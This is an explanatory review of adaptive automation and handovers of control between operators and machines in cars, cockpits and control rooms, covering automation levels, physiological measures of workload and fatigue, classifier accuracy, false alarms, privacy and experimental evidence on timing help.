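# Adaptive handover of control between people and machines

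## What is a handover of control, and when is it adaptive?

A handover of control happens when a task passes from a person to a machine, or from a machine to a person. For example, a driver joins a motorway and presses a button to let the car steer, brake and keep its distance from the traffic ahead. Later, the lane markings run out at some roadworks, a tone sounds, and the driver takes the wheel again. Pilots and autopilots exchange work in the same way on ordinary flights. Some handovers are for convenience, while others happen because one party can no longer do its part, such as when the driver has fallen asleep or the car has reached a road layout that its software's designers never considered.

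*A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving* (Lu and de Winter, 2015) sorts the possible handovers in a car by who starts the change and who is in control after it.

| | The person receives control | The machine receives control |
|---|---|---|
| The person starts the change | A driver notices that the car has missed an obstacle, and takes the wheel | A driver switches on automatic steering after joining the motorway |
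| The machine starts the change | The car detects an accident ahead that it cannot deal with, and signals the driver to take over | The car takes control from a driver who is having a heart attack |

The grid is useful because it separates receivers who are likely to be ready from those who may not be. A party that starts a change to take control has usually prepared for it. A driver who gets the task because the car has given it up may have been reading email. Most simulator experiments study handovers started by the car, and Lu and de Winter suggest that this may be because they carry the risk of a serious accident.

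Not every use of the controls is a handover. A driver who raises the set speed without switching off the cruise control gives the machine a new instruction, but the machine still does the task. A driver can also stop or resume watching the road while the car keeps steering. Lu and de Winter treat this as a change of monitoring, which matters a good deal for what happens next but does not transfer control.

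In all four cells of the table, person and machine take turns, which engineers call trading control. They can also share control by acting on the same control at the same time, so influence can shift by degrees. For example, a lane-keeping system adds a little torque to the steering wheel while the driver steers. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, uses "sharing" more broadly to include a driver who steers while the cruise control holds the speed, even though each then operates a separate control.

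### The fixed division of tasks

At first, engineers fixed the division of work between people and machines during design. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a list of what each does better. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large store of information, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. A designer could use the list to assign each function to whichever was better at it. Some designers instead automated everything the technology allowed and left the rest to people, and others automated a function only where a machine was cheaper than a worker.

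The list compared people with the machines of its day, and a car that finds the white lines on a road already does something the list said people do better. The engineer Thomas Sheridan pointed out that a useful comparison needs data about the particular context, which mostly do not exist. Inagaki adds that even a correct comparison will not hold at all times, because operators tire after long hours and struggle under time pressure. His example is navigation in an airliner, which has a horizontal part and a vertical part. Pilots usually do both during takeoff. They may give the vertical part to the automation in the climb and often give it both parts in cruise, then take one back for the descent. If the division had to stay fixed for the whole flight, none of the four possible divisions would be practical.

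A machine rarely does all of a task or none of it, and a level of automation is a position on the scale between the two. Sheridan and William Verplank devised the original ten-step scale in 1978. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out that action if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. At level 7 it acts first and informs the person afterwards. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. Inagaki places the important division between levels 5 and 6, because up to level 5 the machine does nothing without the person's consent.

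A machine can be at different levels of automation for different parts of a job. An airliner's collision-avoidance system works out by itself that another aircraft is too close, but it only recommends a climb or descent. The pilots have to carry it out, so the system is at level 4 for action.

### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what happens to the people in a system once designers have automated all they can. She was writing mainly about industrial process plants, where the operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

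According to the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Taking over is even harder, because manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. After a long time spent only watching, an experienced operator may control the plant like a novice.

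The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Workers in manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm does not have that long to prepare. And since the machine tends to hand over control when something unusual is happening, the person who takes over needs above-average skill and a lighter workload than usual at that moment.

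Automation gives operators less practice, but they must still handle the difficult situations. Making the machine more reliable does not solve this problem, because the less often it fails, the less practice its operators get. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Bainbridge's operator lacks what human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call situation awareness. This is a person's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Someone who has stopped following a task because a machine was doing it is "out of the loop". The motorway driver who looks up from a phone may see the roadworks immediately but not know that a lorry is alongside.

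Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and from plants she knew of, and early laboratory tests did not all support her. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) reviewed these tests for the US Navy in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*. In a 1981 experiment by Wickens and Kessel, people who controlled a tracking task by hand noticed a sudden change in its behaviour faster than people who only watched. Fuld, Liu and Wickens found the reverse in 1987 with a task of assigning customers to queues, but the people watching saw a replay of their own earlier decisions, which may have helped them spot the errors. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that passive watching might do harm only in continuous tracking tasks, which include steering a car.

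### Letting the division change

If neither the person nor the machine is always better, the division of work can change while the work goes on. In adaptive automation, the system changes who does what in response to the person's state, the task or its own state. In adaptable automation, the person decides when to make the change. The top row of the table above is adaptable automation and the bottom row is adaptive. A handover's trigger is the measurement or event that starts it, such as a rise in heart rate, a queue of unfinished jobs or a failed sensor.

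In *Adaptive Automation*, a review of 181 documents, Bernabei and Costantino (2024) make the same distinction, based on who has the authority to start the switch. They add a hybrid form in which that authority can itself move between person and machine. However, they then use "adaptive automation" loosely for all three forms, as other researchers do.

A system is not adaptive just because control changes hands during operation. Inagaki describes a crew who have programmed an automatic landing. Because of strong winds, an air traffic controller sends them to the opposite end of the runway, where the approach has no equipment for automatic landings. The pilots disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand over mountains, under time pressure. Control changes hands here, but not through a system rule based on the crew's workload or the safety of the flight, and the handover gives the pilots more to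 do when they are already busy.

The idea of adaptive automation came out of cockpit research. In 1974, researchers at the University of Illinois began a project, funded by the US Air Force, to apply artificial intelligence to cockpits. William Rouse later recalled that the investigators first focused on getting the technology to work and gave less thought to how pilots would deal with it. Then they found situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. Fitts's list did not help them with this problem, and they began to ask why a task had to belong permanently to one party if either could do it acceptably. Rouse called help that varies with the situation "adaptive aiding".

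Early triggers could be very simple. Bainbridge describes a 1979 study by Chu and Rouse in which the computer took over decisions based on how many other jobs were waiting. The threshold was one job if the operator was also controlling by hand, and three if an autopilot was controlling.

The Pilot's Associate, a joint programme of the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, took the idea further. Its linked software modules assessed the aircraft and its surroundings, responded to threats, and gave the pilot information as needed. The programme also uncovered many gaps in the technology. By the early 1990s the candidate triggers included critical events in a mission, measured workload, signals from the pilot's body, and predictions from models of pilot performance. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that design advice still rested mostly on "armchair" analysis and that there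 was little evidence that pilots could use such aids efficiently.

### Levels 2, 3 and 4 in a car

Cars have their own scale, and its numbers do not correspond to Sheridan and Verplank's. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers, runs from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the ones that matter for handovers, and they differ in what the person must do.

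At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the person is still the driver. The system cannot recognise some events, so the driver has to watch the road and take over at once when necessary, whether or not the car gives a warning. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, describes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor." A Level 2 car can be very capable. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* reports that Mercedes gives this rating to a system that drives through city streets from starting point to destination, and the driver must still pay attention and keep both hands on the wheel.

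In Level 3 driving, the car drives itself and the driver may look away, but the driver must take control when the car issues a takeover request. The automation works only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. The car issues the request when it is about to leave that domain or detects a fault in itself. The takeover time runs from the request until the driver is in control. The time budget runs from the request until the car can no longer drive safely. The handover works if the takeover time is no longer than the time budget. If the driver does not respond, the standard that defines Level 3 does not require the car to reach safety by itself, although some cars can do so in limited conditions.

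A person in a Level 4 car is a passenger and may sleep. The car may still prompt someone to take over driving beyond its domain. If nobody does, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means it reaches a safe state by itself, usually by stopping.

These levels describe what designers expect a person to do, which may differ from what the person is doing. A person who neglects the road at Level 2 is still the driver. The level depends on which feature is switched on, so one car can pass through several levels in a single trip. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) argues that the level in use at a given moment matters more for everyday safety than the fixed label.

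Level 3 depends most on a good handover, and carmakers have wavered over offering it. BMW introduced it in March 2024 as a 6,000-euro option on the 7 Series, for motorway driving at up to 60 km/h. It then left the option out of the 2026 facelift, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*; Mercedes had already pulled back from Level 3. Volkswagen, by contrast, has begun Level 3 tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims for deliveries in 2027, Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

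### The less able receiver

The party that receives the task in a handover may be the less able of the two. A car issues a takeover request because it has met a difficult situation, which the driver must then handle, perhaps after not looking at the road for twenty minutes. Conversely, a car may have to take over because the driver's heart has failed, on a country road that its automation wasn't designed for. Lu and de Winter take from earlier research the principle that whoever starts a handover should know how well the other party can drive at that moment. This is hard for both drivers and cars to assess.

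In a 1988 analysis quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues, McDaniel estimated that a fighter pilot who is continuously watching an automated function can take over about one second after it fails. A pilot who is busy with something else needs several seconds, because he has to notice the failure, work out what has failed, recover his sense of the situation and decide what to do. McDaniel wrote that in many situations the aircraft would not survive that long. The pilot therefore has to keep watching the function, so automating it frees none of his attention.

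## How can a machine tell that its operator is overloaded, tired or incapacitated?

A machine needs to detect its operator's condition so that it can take work from a struggling operator or give some back to a bored one. An overloaded operator has more to do than one person can attend to, as when several pilots call an air traffic controller at once. An underloaded operator has so little to do that their attention drifts. A tired operator can handle less work than when rested, and an incapacitated one, for example after a stroke, cannot do the work at all.

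These conditions develop at different speeds and need different remedies. Overload can come and go within a minute, so the sensor has to be quick, and the remedy is to take some work away. Taking work away from an underloaded operator makes matters worse. De Greef and Arciszewski write in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* that underload can be as disastrous as overload, and they want automation to keep the operator's workload between an upper and a lower limit. Fatigue leaves time to arrange a break, but Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* that operators may not notice it building up.

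Sudden incapacitation may give no gradual change to measure, so the clearest sign is a missing response. Many trains brake automatically if the driver releases a pedal or ignores a periodic prompt, and airline crews learn to suspect incapacitation when a colleague fails to answer two calls in a row. The airline check is lost if only one pilot is awake in the cockpit, as some propose for cruise flight. Sensors on the body could help, but one that detects a cardiac arrest might miss a stroke.

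### Kinds of trigger

*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) sorts the triggers for adaptation into five classes. Operator triggers include requests from the operator and any measurement or estimate of the operator's state. System triggers depend on the machine's own state or mode, environment triggers on outside conditions and events, and task triggers on the stage the work has reached. The fifth class covers times and places, such as a point ten miles before an airliner starts its descent. A system also needs a rule for when to switch back. Feigh and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to this, even though autopilots that disconnected unexpectedly have caused accidents.

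The simplest trigger for a handover is a request from the operator. This needs no sensor, but it takes time and attention, which an overloaded person doesn't have. De Greef and Arciszewski expect such a person to neglect the extra task of switching. A supervisor could make the request instead, but would probably want some independent measurement to base it on.

Critical events belong to the environment class. On a warship, for instance, the automation can step in when a hostile missile comes within a set distance and the crew has not engaged it, or when an unidentified aircraft crosses a safety boundary. Such a trigger reacts immediately, and software can often predict the crossing. But it measures nothing about the officer, who may have missed the aircraft or may have seen it and be putting off a decision with serious consequences. Designers must also list the dangerous events beforehand.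 De Greef and Arciszewski use these triggers as a safety net for single items that a crew has missed, and use other triggers to relieve a crew that is overloaded overall.

One operator trigger is a drop in measured performance, such as slower responses or a car wandering in its lane. In laboratories, researchers often add a second task, such as responding to lights, to estimate how much capacity the person has left. De Greef and Arciszewski consider this unworkable on a real ship. Performance on the main task is harder to score, because nobody may know until later whether an officer identified an aircraft correctly. It also reveals a problem only after the person has started to slow down or make mistakes. When the machine is already doing the work, as in Level 3 driving, there is almost no human performance to measure.

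A model can instead predict workload from the task. De Greef and Arciszewski estimate it from the number of ships and aircraft that a crew has to follow and how complicated each one is. The estimate changes as soon as the situation does and requires no sensors on anyone's body. But twenty aircraft may be routine for a rested expert and too much for a tired beginner, so De Greef and Arciszewski combine the model with measures of performance.

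Some models simulate the person in more detail. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) starts from a program that imitates a driver's perception and decisions in 50-millisecond steps. It reduces the program's behaviour to a small set of states, then uses a game-solving program to search for a strategy that would keep the car safe whatever the modelled driver did. The guarantee covers only the modelled driver, and the paper tests the method on a simplified driving scenario without human participants.

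### Signals from the body

Bodily signals are available even when a person is doing nothing visible. The best-known brain measure in adaptive automation is the engagement index, which comes from NASA. Electrodes on the scalp record small voltages, and software calculates the strength, or power, of the waves in different frequency bands. Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, used theta waves of 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha waves of 8 to 13 and beta waves of 13 to 22. The index is:

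engagement = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

*AttentivU* (2019) explains that beta power in the EEG tends to rise when a person is attentive, while more alpha and theta power goes with rest and lower alertness. An index of attention can therefore be calculated by dividing beta power by the sum of alpha and theta power. If beta power is 6 units, alpha 8 and theta 4, the index is 0.5. If beta then rises to 8 while alpha falls to 5 and theta to 3, the index doubles to 1.

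Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, chose this formula by testing candidates in a feedback loop. Participants did a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. Under negative feedback, the person took over when the index fell and the machine took over when it rose. If an index follows engagement, this should cause frequent switches, because manual control raises engagement, which soon returns the task to the machine. Reversing the rule should produce longer spells in one mode. This formula showed the pattern most strongly, but only six people took part. Freeman repeated the test with 36 people, 12 for each of three indices, and again found the expected difference consistently only for this one. Participants also tracked slightly better under negative feedback.

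Freeman's system used electrodes at four sites on the top and back of the head. It calculated the index over a 40-second window and updated it every two seconds. After a sudden change, a simple average of that length takes about 20 seconds to move halfway to its new value, which is slow for an emergency. The system also responded only to whether the index was rising or falling, regardless of its level, so it would have taken the task away from a drowsy person whose index was low but rising. Later developers who used the index in adaptive games found it unstable, and *Toward a Hybrid Passive BCI for the Modulation of Sustained Attention* (2019) describes a remedy, setting thresholds for each person during a calibration session.

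A high index doesn't guarantee that the person is aware of everything important. *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* (2024) cites a study in real aircraft where the index rose in difficult conditions, yet pilots missed more of the sounds they were supposed to detect. They were probably absorbed in flying. A machine that treated the high index as a sign of readiness might have given them more work at the wrong moment.

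Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. One common measure is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. For intervals of 800, 810 and 790 milliseconds, the differences are 10 and −20, so the measure is about 16 milliseconds. It tends to fall under mental strain, but breathing, movement and posture also change it.

Other heart measures, which compare slow and fast rhythms in heart-rate variation, need longer recordings. In *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress* (2026), Xu, Cao and colleagues calculated one such ratio for flight segments of 56 to 158 seconds. Its reliability was 0.007 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so it was useless at that length. They cite earlier work that found the ratio invalid for recordings shorter than about three minutes. A system that must react within seconds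 therefore needs simpler measures such as heart rate.

Heart and skin signals are also ambiguous. A person who works harder to keep up with a growing task may show strong bodily signs of effort and still perform well, so taking the task away might not help. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, but Xu and colleagues warn that sweating in a cockpit may come from heat, physical effort, novelty or the presence of an instructor as well as stress.

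Pupils widen within a second or so as mental effort increases, and a camera can measure this without touching the person. But pupils also widen in dim light, often by more than they do with mental effort. Driving in and out of the shade of trees will cause large changes in a driver's pupils that have nothing to do with workload.

The usual measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, commonly defined as the percentage of time, over a minute or more, that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. If a camera takes 1,800 pictures in a minute and the eyes are closed in 270 of them, PERCLOS is 15%. Normal blinks are brief and add little, so a high figure mostly reflects slow, heavy closures. PERCLOS does not detect overload, and its long window makes it slow to detect a collapse. Dark glasses can hide the eyes from the camera, a downward glance can look like a closed eye, and a tired person may stop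 paying attention with their eyes open.

Combining sensors can help a machine estimate how aware its operator is of the situation. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, had 31 people operate a simplified aircraft simulator while wearing six kinds of sensor. About every two minutes, they paused the simulation, blanked the display and asked 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a fuel tank was about to fall below its limit. A model that combined all six sensors predicted about 41% of the variation in total awareness scores on data not used to build it. A version that used only brain waves and eye tracking did about as well, at 48%.

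Every participant contributed data to both training and testing, so the predictions were not tested on new people. Smith and colleagues also averaged each score over three consecutive pauses, so some test scores shared answers with training scores, which may make the predictions look more accurate than they are. They doubt such predictions are ready for real-time use.

### Training a classifier

Researchers train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which patterns go with which state, because few of these signals have a fixed threshold for overload. *Monitoring pilots' mental workload in real flight conditions* (Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from pilots during two circuits of an airfield. Each pilot watched an instructor fly the first circuit, which counted as low workload, and then flew the second, which counted as high workload.

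The researchers cut each pilot's brain-wave recording into two-second pieces. For each piece they calculated 72 numbers, such as the power in each frequency band at each of six electrodes, and kept the 25 that best separated the two circuits. They divided the pieces into nine parts, trained the classifier on eight, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Accuracy averaged 84.6% over 17 pilots, compared with the 70% earlier researchers got from the same flights, but it varied between pilots, with 97% for one and 60% for another.

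The classifiers may have learned something other than workload. Pilots move their hands and eyes much more when flying than when watching, and scalp electrodes pick up electrical signals from muscles. The low-workload circuit always came before the high-workload one, so a gradual change in the contact between electrodes and skin could also have helped the classifiers tell them apart. The researchers trained and tested each classifier on the same pilot, so the results do not show whether it would work on another pilot.

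Three other recent studies did test their classifiers on people whose data was not used in training. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of brain-wave recordings. *Neuro-Informed Joint Learning Enhances Cognitive Workload Decoding in Portable BCIs* (2025) used a headband in a driving simulator. Xu and colleagues recorded the heartbeat, skin conductance and skin temperature of pilots in real Cessna training flights.

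| Study | People and setting | States to tell apart | Tested on the same person | Tested on a new person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haseeb and colleagues | 17 pilots, real flight | watching, flying | 85% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 48 people, laboratory | rest, multitasking | 96% | 81% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 36 people, laboratory | rest, mental arithmetic | 88% | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 air traffic controllers, simulated work | five levels, from rest to emergency | 82% | 29% |
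| *Neuro-Informed Joint Learning* | 21 people, driving simulator | low, medium, high load | – | 63% |
| Xu and colleagues | 35 pilots, real flight | more or less workload than expected | 0.79 (F1) | 0.60 (F1) |
| Xu and colleagues | 35 pilots, real flight | more or less stress than expected | 0.85 (F1) | 0.61 (F1) |

The F1 score in the last two rows combines the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Random guessing between two equally common states scores about 0.5, so 0.60 on a new pilot is only a little better than chance. For the controllers, the classifier was right 29% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common levels. Its training data came from only seven other people, which probably contributed to this low accuracy.

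Zhang and colleagues explain that brain signals transfer badly between people because the pattern of connections between brain regions varies so much that one person's recordings from two different tasks are often more alike than two people's recordings from the same task. A classifier can thus do well on people it was trained on by learning their individual patterns, which are no use with anyone else. Some results are better. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers* (2026) cites a study that reached 82.6% on new pilots, but in simulated flight.

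Even the high scores on familiar people may overstate what a classifier can do. Xu and colleagues cut their recordings into 30-second pieces that started every 10 seconds, so each piece shared 20 seconds of data with the next. When they trained on some pieces and tested on the others, much of the test data also appeared in the training data. When they instead tested on a whole flight segment, such as the landing, and trained only on the same pilot's other segments, the best score dropped to 0.53 for stress and 0.39 for workload. This test is unstable because there were only four segments per pilot, but it gives little reason to think a short calibration flight would be enough.

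Xu and colleagues labelled each flight segment by comparing the rating the pilot gave after it with that pilot's average over the whole flight. That average is available only once the flight is over, so they suggest debriefing after training flights as the most likely early use.

Accuracy also changes from day to day. Electrodes sit in slightly different places, and people sleep badly or drink more coffee. The largest drop among these studies is in *Incorporation of Multiple-Days Information to Improve the Generalization of EEG-Based Emotion Recognition* (2018), which reports over 98% accuracy in separating three emotional states on the day of training and about 60% on other days. Average accuracy on workload was never high in *Open multi-session and multi-task EEG cognitive Dataset for passive brain-computer Interface Applications* (2023), but it varied less, between 64% and 70% over three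 sessions.

A change of task can be even harder for a workload model to handle, according to *An EEG-based mental workload estimator trained on working memory task* (2014). *REVELIO* (2025) trained models on memory tests, driving and computer games, then moved them between these activities and found that their confidence became unreliable, most of all when they moved to or from driving. When a well-calibrated model gives a 90% probability of high workload, workload is high nine times out of ten. If the stated probability no longer matches the real one, a designer cannot use it to decide when the machine should step in.

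### False alarms and the machine's response

When a condition is rare, even a very good detector can give mostly false alarms. Suppose that pilots become incapacitated once in every 10,000 flight hours, and that a detector catches 99% of these cases and gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours. Over a million flight hours, it will catch 99 of 100 incapacitations and give 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

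Catching the last 1% of cases would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. The false-alarm rate matters much more, and it would have to fall to about one in 10,000 hours for even half the alarms to be real.

A machine that diverted the flight or locked the pilot out of the controls at every alarm would therefore usually be overriding a healthy pilot. It could reduce these mistakes by first checking whether the pilot responds. Suppose an alarm only switches on a light, and the machine takes over if the pilot does not press a button within ten seconds. If healthy pilots respond 99 times out of 100, only 10 of the 1,000 false alarms lead to a takeover, while all 99 detected incapacitations still do, so about 10 of every 11 takeovers are justified. The real gain would probably be smaller, because whatever caused the false alarm might also delay the response, as when a pilot has turned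 around to reach for something. Ten seconds may also be too long just before landing.

The machine can therefore respond more strongly as the evidence and the danger grow. Hajnorouzi and colleagues give the example of a car that detects an inattentive driver early and issues a slight alert, then brakes hard if the driver does not react. Weak evidence can justify a step that does little harm if the machine is wrong. Feigh and colleagues describe a system for soldiers that holds back messages when it detects high workload and lets the soldier call them up later. If it misjudges the soldier's state, the usual result is a delayed message.

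Overload is much more common than incapacitation, but workload classifiers are also much less accurate than the imaginary detector above. Zhang and colleagues achieved 81% accuracy on new people. If a classifier is right that often both when a person is overloaded and when they are not, and the person is overloaded 5% of the time, about four out of five alarms will be false. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove some of these but slow the response, and it would not help with a person whose normal brain activity the classifier labels as overload.

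### Privacy

Operators may object to being watched this closely. Grzeszczuk and colleagues, one of whom has worked as an air traffic controller, acknowledge the fear that employers will use constant monitoring to judge staff and get rid of some of them. A record showing that a controller was tired at 4 a.m. could help improve the shift pattern, or it could be used against the controller after an incident. Heart recordings also worry pilots, who can lose their medical certificate, and with it their job, if a sensor reveals an illness.

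Removing names from brain-wave recordings may not make them anonymous. *Person-identifying brainprints are stably embedded in EEG mindprints* (2022) trained a classifier to recognise which of ten people a recording came from. The classifier still did better than chance on recordings made up to four weeks later, although its accuracy fell with time. The individual differences that make this possible also make it hard to use one person's classifier on another.

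Grzeszczuk and colleagues reply that monitoring should support operators, and that it may be more acceptable if introduced openly and gradually. They propose starting with volunteers playing computer games, dropping any sensors that prove unnecessary, and only then moving to realistic simulators and real work. Operators might also benefit directly, for example if eye-tracking data led to a better workstation layout. They reported that projects to monitor controllers and crews were still in testing.

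These are reasonable steps, but openness alone does not stop an employer from using the data in a later dismissal. A firmer safeguard is to process the signals on the spot, pass on only the estimated state and delete the recording, with a binding rule against using the results in personnel decisions. Deleting the recordings reduces accuracy, because the classifiers in the table did best on people whose earlier recordings they had been trained on. Recognising the same person's fatigue next month requires keeping those recordings, or at least a model made from them.

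## Does moving tasks according to the operator's state improve performance?

Several laboratory experiments have found that people perform better when a machine takes over work at busy moments, but few can separate the benefit of the timing from the benefit of the help itself. A pilot who is steering an aircraft and managing its fuel will usually do better if an autopilot holds the altitude, regardless of when it comes on. To show that adaptation is worthwhile, an experiment has to compare help that follows the operator's state with the same help given at other times.

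The strictest way to test this is to use a yoked control group. Researchers pair each person in this group with someone in the adaptive group and give both help at exactly the same moments. For example, if the machine takes over the adaptive person's task from minute 4 to minute 7 because their brain waves indicate a high workload, it also takes over the partner's task for those minutes, regardless of the partner's state. Both people get the same amount of help and the same number of switches, so if the adaptive group does better, the likely reason is timing the help to the operator's state.

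### Help at the right time

Prinzel and colleagues tested this in 2003. Students in an adaptive group did a tracking task by hand until their brain waves showed a rise in workload, and then the automation helped them. A yoked group got help on the same schedule as the adaptive group, and a third group got it at random times. The adaptive group tracked better than the other two and rated its workload lower. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) describe the experiment in *Adaptive Automation: Current Status and Challenges*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but credit it to Sebok and colleagues.

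This is good evidence that timing matters, but it doesn't show whether the adaptive group improved or the other two got worse. A yoked participant may get the task back at the worst moment. To tell which happened, an experiment also needs a group whose tasks never move.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn studied 24 pilots and reported the results in *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, a book Scerbo and Mouloua edited after a 1998 conference. Each pilot flew a simulator for an hour, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines and occasionally failed. The tracking was hard for the first and last 20 minutes and easy for the middle 20, similar to the takeoff, landing and cruise phases of a flight.

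For eight of the pilots, the machine held altitude during the hard phases and gave them engine monitoring for ten minutes in the easy phase. Another eight had the reverse, which the researchers called "clumsy" automation, and the last eight had tasks that never moved. The pilots with well-timed help did better than the others on all three tasks and reported a lower workload. The clumsy group did about as well as the pilots whose tasks never moved, so badly timed help had little benefit but also did little harm.

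However, reversing the schedule also changed the amount of help. The well-timed group had the altitude hold for 40 minutes and the clumsy group had it for 20. A yoked design would have kept the time equal. The researchers also timed the help by the difficulty of the task, which they had set themselves, and did not measure the pilots' state. An airline that knows takeoff and landing are the busiest phases could get the same benefit from a timetable, without any sensors.

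Traffic played the same role in an earlier study by Hilburn and colleagues (1997), which the three researchers summarise. Air traffic controllers used a program that calculated efficient descent paths for arriving aircraft. Bodily measures showed a lower workload when the program came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on or came on only in light traffic. In heavy traffic, the controllers' pupils were about as wide with the program always on as with it always off. This may mean that constant help made no difference, or that their pupils could not widen much further.

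Wilson and Russell (2007) used signals from the body. Their participants controlled four simulated drones and chose targets to bomb according to set rules. When brain, heart and eye signals indicated that a participant was overloaded, the system slowed the task down and gave quicker access to messages about the drones' condition. O'Hara and Higgins report that performance was 50% better with this help than without it. That comparison cannot show whether the timing of the help mattered, because a slower task would have been easier at any time.

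### Adaptive help compared with constant help

Parasuraman and colleagues (2009), Calhoun and colleagues (2011 and 2012), Cosenzo and colleagues (2010), and de Visser and Parasuraman (2011) tested whether help that comes and goes is better than help that is always on. Participants supervised simulated drones or ground robots, and the help increased when their performance dropped or when they had more to do. None of the studies used bodily signals.

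| Experiment | What increased the help | Results of adaptive help, compared with constant help |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 2009 | Poor detection | More map changes detected, lower workload, similar situation awareness |
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2011 | A low combined score on several tasks | Better image analysis, lower workload, higher rated situation awareness |
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2012 | Poor task performance | Faster and more accurate work, no reliable difference in workload or situation awareness |
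| Cosenzo and colleagues, 2010 | More targets on the display | Better threat detection, no difference in detecting map changes or in workload |
| de Visser and Parasuraman, 2011 | More vehicles to control | Similar detection, lower workload, better situation awareness |

Most of these results favour adaptive help, but they differ in what improved. In one experiment people worked better but did not feel less busy, and in another they only felt less busy. In a less favourable follow-up to Cosenzo's experiment, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) found that high levels of automation helped whether or not people were busy, and that switching hurt performance when they were busiest. They thought switching might distract people who already had too much to do.

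The amount of automation may matter more than its timing. Kaber and Endsley (2004) had students track and eliminate moving targets while doing a second monitoring task. They switched automation at a low, intermediate or high level on and off on a fixed schedule, and compared this with fully manual and fully automatic work. The level of automation had a larger effect than the timing on main-task performance, which was best at low levels, and on situation awareness, which was highest at intermediate levels. The timing mainly affected workload and the second task. Because the schedule did not depend on the students' state, the study did not test adaptation to the person.

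### Which part of a task to hand over

Kaber and colleagues (2005) asked which part of a job a machine should take when a person is overloaded. Students cleared simulated aircraft to land, which involved gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. The machine helped with one of these parts whenever a student began to do badly at a separate gauge-watching task. Students performed better when the machine gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed or decided.

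One possible reason is that a person can use information, or let a machine carry out a command, without much extra thought, but a careful person has to work out whether a machine's decision makes sense. Consistent with this, McGarry and colleagues (2005) found that people in a simulated battle who had help with decisions chose more accurately if the machine had also helped them gather information in the previous stage.

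Taylor and colleagues (2013) offered another explanation, that help works best when it relieves the mental capacity the task uses most. Sixty students drove a simulated ground robot, looked for enemies in its video feed and watched a map for changes. These tasks relied mostly on visual attention. About half the students heard a tone when the map changed, and the rest had a system that could drive the robot for them. The students with the tone noticed 55% of the changes, compared with 42% for those with automatic driving. Help with carrying out actions did little here because driving was not what overloaded the students.

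Each student did some runs with the help always on and others with it switching on and off as the task became harder and easier. Heart-rate variability suggested that switching lowered the workload of students helped by the tone and raised it for students helped by automatic driving. Both effects were small, and the students' own ratings did not show this reversal.

The experiment was not a good test of timing, however. The researchers delayed every switch by three minutes to imitate the time a system would need to detect a change in the person. Since the difficulty changed every six minutes in the main part of each run, the help was on for half of the hard time and half of the easy time, so its timing was unrelated to the difficulty overall. A simpler explanation for the higher workload with automatic driving is that these students had to steer by hand for half of each switching run.

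According to O'Hara and Higgins, the experiment showed that adaptive help led to better performance than constant help when it suited the task. But in the map task, students with the tone noticed 60% of changes when it was always on and 50% when it switched. Switching help slightly improved the search for enemies, with students across both groups finding 75% of them, compared with 71% with constant help.

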